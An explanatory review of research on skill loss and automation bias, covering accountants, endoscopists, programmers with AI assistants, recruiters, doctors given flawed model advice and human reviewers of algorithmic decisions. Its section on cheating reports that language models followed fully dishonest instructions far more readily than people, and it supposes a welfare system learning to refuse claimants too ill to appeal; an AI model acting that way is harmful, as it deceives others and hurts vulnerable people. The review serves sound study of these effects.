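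That accountant had never done the work by hand, so this was never-skilling. A colleague had once known how to do it but had forgotten, so only the colleague had a skill to relearn. A manager who saw only the balance sheet could not have told the two apart.

The staff did recover, by studying the regulations, copying the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and checking new calculations against old results. They also wrote manuals, took courses and paid the old program's supplier for advice on the hardest cases. One accountant, who had mainly done general accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked the change. Their manager was frustrated by the decision to drop the program, but thought it was good that staff had to understand the work again.

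This account of the skill loss relies mainly on the memories of three people, and nobody had tested their skills beforehand. Some of the disruption would have happened anyway, because even skilled accountants would have had more work without the program. For *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) returned to the same firm and drew on 25 interviews in all. They describe a loop in which reliable software makes people complacent, so they pay less attention to what it does, understand it less and depend on it more. Managers may not notice, because the results stay good as long as the software runs.

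### Endoscopists with the machine switched off

A larger study from Poland counted what doctors found during colonoscopies. In late 2021, four centres installed software that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the software was on or off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before installation with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, to let doctors get used to the software. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

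The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. HRD's *Skill decay*, a trade article, says the 2026 International AI Safety Report cites a study in which detection fell by 6%. If this is the study, that figure understates the result, because a fall of 6 percentage points is about a fifth of the original rate.

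The comparison between before and after the software was installed is observational, so anything else that changed around the end of 2021 could have caused the fall. The study took place inside a randomised trial, but the randomisation only determined whether the software was on after installation.

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other reasons for an examination. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. The patients whom doctors examined without it were slightly younger than before (a median age of 59 instead of 62), and more of them were men (45% instead of 38%). Adenomas are less common in younger people and more common in men. Statistical adjustment can account for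 age and sex, but not for unrecorded differences. The researchers did not know the reason for the examination for 37% of patients, and they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

The fall was also very uneven, as the detection rates at the four centres show:

| Centre | Before | After, without the software | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
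| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The figures fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, because an unusually high figure is often partly luck and the next one tends to be lower.

When doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from the 28.4% they had managed without it a few months earlier. Yet such software usually raises detection, as it did in the American veterans' hospitals. Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that the doctors had become so much worse at finding adenomas themselves that the software only partly made up for it. They also suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to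 find, in which case much of the apparent loss of skill would not be real. The study cannot determine which explanation is right.

Disuse is an unlikely cause. In the second period, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the software, and three months of that can hardly undo decades of practice. Reduced attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on such systems become less motivated and less focused when working without them. If so, "deskilling" is a misleading name, because the effect might pass once doctors started looking carefully again.

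It is also unclear whether patients were worse off. Advanced adenomas, the kind more likely to become cancer, averaged 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after. But advanced adenomas are so uncommon that the study could have missed a rise or fall of nearly half.

A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023, which had detection software in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and kept a running score of whether each doctor found more or fewer adenomas than expected. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced the software got better at finding them, even when working without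 it. The other doctors neither improved nor declined.

The good detectors may have learned from what the software pointed out, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it, so they may have improved for some other reason. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but warns that it comes from a single centre and that people who developed the software were on the study team.

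The journal published an exchange about the study in February 2026. In their letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors had found a higher proportion of dangerous growths without the software. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% in the unaided group and 0.7% in the aided group, while high-grade adenomas made up 4.6% and 3.0% respectively. They suggested that the software distracts doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths.

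In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers reported 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers without the software, and 72 high-grade adenomas and 16 cancers with it. The two groups had the same number of patients, so the percentages must be shares of the growths found, not of patients. Per patient, high-grade adenomas were almost equally common in both groups. Fewer cancers were found with the software, but the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, and doctors are unlikely to have missed many of that size because of a distracting marker. As the reply suggests, the groups probably differed in some way that the matching did not capture.

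Together, the two studies give little reason to think that experienced endoscopists permanently lose their skill, though they may look less carefully for a time. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work under both conditions in random order.

### Moral skill

Spotting a growth is mostly a matter of perception, and a laboratory can check the answer. Deciding whether a frail patient of 88 should have a colonoscopy at all takes judgement, which neither study measured. The pilots with a faulty altimeter had to decide which reading to trust, but that question also had a correct answer. The accountants' work came closest to this kind of judgement, because the Finnish rules gave little practical guidance. The pilots' results suggest that thinking skills fade sooner than well-practised movements. This is some reason to worry about judgement,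 although remembering the next step in a procedure is a different skill.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that automation can also cause moral deskilling. She starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues, like skills, through practice. Honest people, for example, have learned whom to tell the truth, when and how. Moral skill does not guarantee virtue, since people may know what is right and not do it, but without it even well-meaning people will make mistakes. Soldiers develop this skill partly by deciding when and how to use force. If machines take over those decisions, soldiers will have fewer chances to develop it, and Vallor thinks the risk remains even if a person supervises the machine. An army without this skill would find it harder to show restraint, and its soldiers would differ less from mercenaries.

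The argument also applies to Owen's welfare office. A caseworker who has read several hundred covering letters has some idea of how to recognise hardship and when a claimant is leaving something out. If software reads the letters, her successors may never learn to notice details such as the mention of a funeral.

Practice does not always improve moral judgement, however. The Dutch official who turned down students he had seen arriving by car had plenty of practice. If Bainbridge is right that knowledge of this kind needs feedback, a caseworker who never hears what happened to the people she refused may only become quicker, without correcting her mistakes. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description* raises the possibility that people could acquire moral skill purely intellectually, in which case discussing difficult cases might replace deciding them. But the philosophers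 behind the project expect to argue that moral judgement needs a sensitivity that people are unlikely to have without relevant experience.

Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question, and that there have been false alarms before, such as the fear in the 1920s that the telephone would ruin people's capacity for moral interaction. There still seems to be no direct evidence of moral deskilling at work. The studies of pilots, accountants and endoscopists did not test for it, and short experiments on learning with AI mostly test other skills.

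A welfare office could test for skill loss by giving caseworkers the same kind of difficult letters before the software arrives and again two years later, and comparing their responses with those of caseworkers at an office that has not yet adopted it. The letters have no answer key, but researchers could count how often caseworkers noticed the funeral or asked what a refusal would lead to. Researchers would find it harder to judge whether caseworkers gave the funeral the right weight.

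### Skills that people can let go

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that organisations have to accept the loss of obsolete skills to benefit from technology, and that maintaining those skills takes time people could spend learning something more useful. Few drivers of automatic cars, for example, need to practise changing gear. Losing a skill becomes a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand, as the Finnish accountants did for their clients' tax reports.

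How much a lost skill matters also depends on how quickly people would need it back. The accountants had months to relearn theirs, and somebody could correct the faulty accounts, but a pilot close to a stall has only seconds. Pilots also need some old skills more than others. An airline might reasonably let its pilots forget how to navigate by radio beacon if its aircraft had reliable backups, but they would still need to recognise when an instrument is wrong in order to know when the automation has failed.

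A skill can also be worth having for its own sake. Vallor compares moral skill with handicraft, and thinks it would be sad if people could no longer make beautiful and useful things, even if machines made all they needed. Some workers seem to value their own skills in this way. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

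Maintaining a skill is expensive. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work. That spending is also hardest to justify for those systems. The Finnish accounting manager valued know-how highly but still thought automation was the right choice, because profit margins in the business were so thin. An employer in that position may stop paying for practice but still hold its staff responsible for the results. Ines's old company did much the same when it gave Tom two hours to check 30 names.

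## Experiments on effort, learning and honesty

The Polish endoscopists may have looked less carefully after their centres installed detection software, or they may have had different patients. An experiment can separate these explanations by randomly assigning who gets a machine's help. Researchers have run such experiments to test whether people with this help learn less, check less and cheat more.

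### Programmers with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. A random half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if they asked. The others had only the instructions and a web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

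The programmers with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the study. Anthropic's chart shows about 65% for the second group, which fits better with the gap of 4.15 points out of 27 that Shen and Tamkin report. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The programmers with the assistant were also about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

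The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had more practice at this because they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had the assistant. Some of the errors involved the features of Trio that the quiz covered. Debugging is probably the skill people will need most to supervise code that machines write.

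Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the assistant's users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | Programmers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
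| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Let it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The programmers who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those who had no assistant. Those who typed out the assistant's code by hand did no better than those who pasted it. Similarly, Bainbridge's operators could copy down readings without noticing what they were.

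These groups are very small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have asked more questions and learned more. The participants also had little reason to master Trio. They received a flat $150, the researchers told them to work fast, and most would probably never need the library again. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so the results are not only about novices, although Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior.

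In the first pilot study, about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin eventually moved to a platform where they could check the screen recordings. An employer who wants trainees to practise unaided might have similar trouble.

### Giving up sooner

People also learn by persisting with a problem they find hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes, with 1,222 participants in total. Two used fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and the third used reading comprehension. Randomly chosen participants had a chatbot beside the problem. In the fraction experiments, the chatbot already had the solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers removed the chatbot without warning before the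 last three problems. Participants could skip any problem and faced no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Last three problems, without AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
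| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but people who could not do fractions could pass this check if the chatbot gave them the answers, so weak participants stayed in the AI group and were removed from the other. The second experiment fixed this flaw by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The reading experiment did find more skipping, but its final analysis included only 168 people. The evidence that people did worse after losing the chatbot is fairly good, but the evidence that they gave up sooner is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

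In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had a chatbot, and those who had ignored it solved 89%. All these groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but that test was easy and may not have measured differences in motivation.

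*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Again, this may be because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help. The study also found that people consistently did better with AI than they would without it.

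### Help that improved later work

Other experiments have found that AI help can improve what people do later without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of them did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students allowed to use it scored about 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later their lead was about 4 points, which was borderline statistically significant. They also wrote somewhat better essays that week, again without AI.

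Part of the first result may not reflect learning, because more students with access to AI than without it broke the rules during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the rule-breaking accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules in the test a week later.

Here too, the way students used AI seemed to matter. Those who had it write for them handed in much better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later. Students who asked it to explain things kept most of their gain. But only 9% of the AI users relied on it purely for writing, so the comparison is based on only a few people.

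Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 58th percentile. The coding and fractions results are therefore not typical of the literature.

Time and rewards may explain some of the disagreement. The undergraduates had 35 minutes whether or not they used AI, so those who used it could spend the time they saved on writing to read about the topic. They also earned a lottery ticket for each correct test answer. The programmers worked under time pressure, and Liu and colleagues paid participants the same however many problems they solved. An employer who buys AI to get through more claims or redundancies in a day puts staff in a situation closer to that of the programmers.

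To find out whether the way people use AI makes the difference, researchers have to assign it at random instead of letting people choose. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several experiments that did so. In one, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students an ordinary chatbot for practising mathematics. These students did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that they took unaided. Another group used the same underlying model with instructions to give hints rather than solutions. They did 127% better in practice than the students without AI, and about as well in the exam. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the extra success in practice did not make the students measurably better at mathematics.

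In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, which Fan also describes, 968 participants practised responding to other people with empathy. AI assessed their attempts and offered guidance only after they had done the whole task themselves. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most of the qualities the researchers measured. Responding with empathy is closer to a caseworker's job than working with fractions is.

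Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes an experiment with about 100 law students, some of whom used AI to pull together the legal sources for a client's problem. All the students then analysed the problem without AI, and those who had used it earlier did better. They were still working on the same problem, though, so they may have had better material rather than better skills. In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise their work. Weak drafts often improved, but some of the strong ones got worse. According to Midwest Frontier AI, the researchers warn that new lawyers may never develop certain skills if they do not learn "to sit with a hard question".

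Contractor and Reyes mention a trial by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, shows that the trial combined access to the tool with training in how to use it, so the training may explain part of the improvement. Senior lawyers may have benefited because they know enough to see why a machine's draft is good or bad. If so, AI is least useful for teaching junior staff, whom firms most need to train.

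### When a better algorithm makes people careless

In the studies of learning, people mostly received correct help. In an office, someone also has to notice when the machine is wrong, and that takes effort. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions because it gives people less reason to make that effort.

In an invented example, a recruiter earns £1 for each applicant she assesses correctly, and would want at least 10p to read a résumé closely because doing so is tiring. With a mediocre algorithm that is right 70% of the time, close reading raises her accuracy to 85%. That earns her an extra 15p per applicant on average, so she reads closely. With a better algorithm that is right 80% of the time, close reading would raise her accuracy to only 87%. The extra 7p is less than the 10p she would want, so she accepts whatever the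 algorithm recommends. Her employer therefore gets 85% of assessments right with the worse algorithm but only 80% with the better one.

Dell'Acqua tested this idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. According to *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), they had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, and the data, including the correct answers, came from an international test of adult skills. Dell'Acqua randomly varied whether recruiters received an algorithm's recommendations and how good these were. Recruiters with the better algorithm were less accurate than those with the worse one. Big Think reports that they also spent less time on each résumé and followed the recommendations more blindly, while those with the worse algorithm stayed alert and improved as they went along.

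Dell'Acqua's finding matters most when the algorithm is good enough to make people relax but still makes mistakes they could catch. It is not a reason for firms to buy bad software. In the invented example, an algorithm that was right 90% of the time would beat the careful recruiter even if nobody checked it. Collins asks in the subtitle whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel, and the case of the managers who overruled their hiring test suggests that it sometimes may be.

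An employer could also give people a reason to stay alert without making the software worse. Airports, for example, sometimes add an image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag to test whether the screener notices. A firm could likewise plant a few wrong recommendations, provided it corrected them before they affected anyone.

### Doctors trained to doubt the machine

Training is another common remedy for automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the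 doctors.

The doctors had received 20 hours of training, but wrong advice still lowered their scores for diagnostic reasoning. Those who saw only correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the wrong advice lowered scores only in the three cases where it appeared, it lowered them by about 28 points in each.

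The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it does not show that the training was useless. No doctors worked without AI either, so it cannot show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice. The researchers made the model's advice wrong in half of the affected doctors' cases. Users might soon stop trusting a real system that failed so often, while one that failed once in a hundred cases would give them little practice at spotting mistakes. The registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists the model as ChatGPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but by Dell'Acqua's argument this could make doctors less likely to notice those that remain.

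### Cheating through a machine

Handing over a task may also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* with a die-roll task, which psychologists commonly use to measure dishonesty. A participant sees a die roll, reports the number and earns more money for reporting a higher number. Someone who sees a two can therefore make a small gain by reporting a six. The researchers know what the die showed, so they can tell who lied.

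Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them. The researchers varied how people instructed it:

- **By rules.** The participant specified what the machine should report for each number on the die.
- **By examples.** The participant chose whether the machine would learn from honest or dishonest reports.
- **By a goal.** The participant told the machine how far to favour profit over accuracy.

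*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found that about 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves. About 75% were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules, and between 12% and 16% were honest when they only set it a goal. People also requested cheating more often when they instructed the machine by examples.

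A likely explanation is that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without telling it themselves. To cheat by setting rules, someone has to tell the machine to report a two as a six, whereas someone who asks for more profit can let the machine work out how to get it. Earlier research suggests that many people cheat only as far as they can still think of themselves as honest, and setting a goal makes that easier. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

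The percentages alone do not prove this explanation, because the researchers had offered profit as an option and some participants may have thought choosing it was a legitimate way to play the game. However, the effect also appeared when participants had to use the machine, so it was not only due to dishonest people choosing to delegate.

Managers mostly give software a goal. The head of Owen's welfare office would probably never write a rule to refuse people who are too ill to appeal. But if she told a system to reduce the cost of each claim, it might learn that refusing such people saves money, because they rarely cause further work. She could honestly say she had never asked for this. She might also prefer not to find out how the system saved the money.

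Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a language model. Participants did not always ask the machine to cheat more than they asked the person to. But when the instructions were fully dishonest, the models were far more likely than people to follow them. Explicitly forbidding the specific kind of cheating made the models follow such instructions less often, but usually did not stop them entirely.

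This points to the loss of a check on dishonesty, which has little to do with skill or accuracy. An organisation relies partly on its staff to refuse improper orders, and a manager who wants something dishonest done has to consider that a subordinate might object or tell someone. Software that obeys removes this obstacle. Newer models may refuse more often than those Köbis and colleagues tested, but a firm would need to test them on the kinds of dishonesty that are tempting in its own work.

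### Caring about the people affected

The die-roll task has no visible victim, because the researchers pay the extra money, so it is little help in judging whether managers who act through an algorithm care less about the people it affects. There is not much direct evidence on this, and the most closely related experiments have mixed results.

In 2010 John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had people either decide how much money to share with a stranger or hire someone to decide for them. The strangers received significantly less when a hired agent decided, and often almost nothing. The agents were human, but hiring one let people get a selfish result without making the selfish choice themselves, as setting a goal did for participants in the die-roll task.

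Experiments by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch in 2019 had a more encouraging result. People who programmed a self-driving car in advance cooperated more with others than people who made the same kind of choices directly. The researchers think that programming made the immediate selfish reward less prominent. Similarly, a manager who has to write a general rule for redundancies might think more about fairness than one who picks the names directly. Telling a system to find the 30 cheapest people to dismiss would not have this benefit.

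In *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation* (2024), Armin Granulo and colleagues found that people managed by an algorithm were less motivated to help their colleagues than people managed by a human. If this holds in real workplaces, algorithms could make an organisation less considerate even if its managers care as much as before. The finding is about workers, however, and an experiment on managers would need to follow people with real authority over somebody's job.

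### From the laboratory to the office

Most of these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a couple of hours, whereas people may work with the same software for years. Over that time the harm could build up, or people could learn to use the software better. The experiment with undergraduates offers a small reason for optimism, because those who had been able to use AI judged its effect more accurately. They expected it to raise their scores by 3 percentage points, which was close to the true effect, while those who had not had it expected about 25. But the effects of AI on learning can last for weeks. Fan describes an experiment with 120 people in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

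The stakes were also low. A participant who would cheat a researcher out of a small sum might not falsify a tax return, and doctors would probably check a diagnosis more carefully if a patient's life depended on it. But in practice doctors also have queues and night shifts, and managers may have far more to gain from a convenient result. It is therefore hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate carelessness and dishonesty.

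What the researchers measured matters even more for the argument about judgement. A programmer who does badly on a quiz about Trio can look up the answers at work, and her score does not show whether she will recognise a bad design next year. The fractions problems, the Trio quiz and the test of the recruiters' assessments all had right answers. The law students' analysis and the practice in empathy came closer to judgement, but those two experiments produced some of the more encouraging results. None of the experiments asked people to decide cases like Owen's over several months, with and without a machine, to see whether they became worse at noticing what mattered.

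Most of the assistants in these studies were chatbots that only answered questions. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents. That seems likely, although some of the lost skills would matter less if the agents rarely needed correcting.

Fan proposes randomly varying whether AI gives people answers, hints or feedback, and linking their records of AI use, with their consent, to their results on later tests taken without it. An employer may be better placed than a university to run such a study on judgement, because its staff will be using the software for years anyway.

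## Studies of people who review machine decisions

The recruiters and doctors in these experiments checked a machine's advice for about an hour, on cases that affected nobody. Many organisations rely on their staff to do this every working day. They let software produce a nearly final decision, subject to human review, in which a person may approve, change or overturn it. Researchers have studied a few of these arrangements in operation, and reviewers behaved very differently from one to another.

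### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. It took eight facts, such as age and education, from existing records, and a clerk entered the answers to 16 more questions during an interview. The program gave the answers between 0 and 8 points and proposed a profile. People in the second profile could apply for training, subsidised jobs and other help. Those in the third, who made up 33% of the unemployed according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), could get very little. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that nobody could appeal against their profile.

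The program was supposed only to advise clerks, who made the final decision, but they changed fewer than 4% of its results. Yet GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of staff called the program useless for their everyday work.

In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) examine why clerks who disliked the program so rarely overruled it. They point to government policy and how offices were run, including electronic surveillance and working conditions. The form also discouraged disagreement, because clerks had to justify changing a profile but not accepting the proposed one.

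Some clerks also disagreed less visibly, by choosing interview answers that would produce the profile they wanted. The records then showed them accepting the computer's result when they had decided it themselves, so the low override rate understates how much judgement clerks used. But nobody could check whether they used that judgement for the people who most needed help or for the ones they liked.

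Even a conscientious clerk would have struggled to tell when a result was wrong. The law required the help to suit each person's needs, but ministry officials had adjusted the formula on trial data to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, partly to divide the budget. They kept the scoring secret until a court ordered its release. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme because parliament had not itself specified which personal data the program could use, and the government dropped the scheme a year later.

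An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing which decisions were wrong, and researchers seldom know this in a working system. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer changes 40. If all 40 were wrong, she has corrected most of the errors. If she picked the 40 at random, she has corrected about two errors and introduced about 38.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

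A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study how people respond when a machine gives them wrong scores. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect of a child, the county's call workers decide whether to send an investigator. From August 2016, a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. Some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

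The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those who should have scored higher, and to about 30% of the rest. The investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range, so the workers' decisions evidently reflected real differences between the families.

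Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The program flagged the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave one alone. Workers had 66% of all flagged cases investigated, and 57% of those that the program had flagged by mistake. In cases with scores below the highest range, they showed little sign of noticing overestimates. Fear of blame could explain this, since a worker is in far more trouble for leaving a child in danger than for sending an investigator to a safe home, but the study did not test that explanation.

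Before the program was introduced, workers ordered investigations in 58% of the cases it would have flagged. Afterwards they did so in 71% of flagged cases, so they were not simply ignoring it. But the "right" score in this study is only what the program would have shown without the fault, and a child with a correctly calculated low score may still have been in danger.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several things helped. The workers had access to the original records, which were correct even when the program had misread them, and time to read them. They were free to disagree with the score. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. The program did not explain its scores. A list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, but workers who had such a list might also have felt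 no need to open the records.

### Doctors who look again

Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed radiologists at a large American hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). Three departments each used an AI tool, one for breast cancer, one for lung cancer and one for estimating a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The tools' results often differed from the doctor's first impression and came without an explanation, which left doctors in all three departments less certain than before.

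Only the lung specialists regularly used the tools' results. When a tool disagreed with them, they tried to work out how its finding related to what they knew and could see in the scan before deciding. The doctors in the other two departments did not do this, and the tools contributed little to their final judgements. All of these radiologists were free to disagree with the tools, so that freedom was not enough to make them examine the results.

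Experience also affects how much people rely on a machine. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used detection software during colonoscopies. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert. Mid-career doctors inspected the bowel themselves and used the software as a second check. Most of the late-career doctors had stopped using it because they found the false alarms distracting. The sample is very small, but it suggests that the people least able to judge the machine rely on it most.

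### What a reviewer needs

*How context matters* (2025), another study of the Polish scheme, complains that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human thinking. It identifies four other kinds of influence on reviewers: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. This fits the cases from Poland, Pennsylvania and the American hospital, where much depended on the reviewer's working conditions. Tom, the personnel manager who had two hours to check 30 redundancies, makes a useful comparison:

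| | Polish clerks | Allegheny call workers | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Too few staff for the number of claimants | Enough to open the records | Four minutes a name |
| Independent information | The interview, but not the scoring | The call and the original records | None, unless he rang a supervisor |
| Authority to disagree | Yes, with a justification | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Yes |
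| Who answers for an override | The clerk who justified it | The worker, and the supervisor in the riskiest cases | Tom |

Tom's authority is of little use without the rest. If he accepts the model's list and it is wrong, he can say he followed the procedure, but if he saves Ines and she turns out to be a poor technician, the mistake is his. A manager who thinks about his own position will therefore sign the list. An employer could reduce this pressure by requiring a short reason for every decision, including those that follow the model. Tom would then need longer to review the list, so Helen would have to give him more than two hours.

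### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how such a reviewer can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The reviewer becomes a "moral crumple zone" that protects the system's reputation and the people who built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

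One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators misread what was happening and made the accident worse, and they received much of the blame.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver rather than the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone and was partly to blame. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that nearly always worked, the kind of task Bainbridge had warned about decades earlier.

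This is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap, because people find someone to blame too easily. Elish's argument does not excuse every operator, but it gives reason to suspect an organisation that calls a reviewer its safeguard without checking whether the reviewer can stop anything.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments have written human oversight of machine decisions into law. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

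Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can escape a restriction on fully automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. A right to ask for human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and can wait. Giving officials discretion does not ensure that they use it well. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate, while American judges have often overruled recommendations to release people, which raised the number of people in jail. The policies that ask for meaningful involvement do not define it. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree, understand the system and avoid depending on it, but Green finds that these conditions either do little to improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

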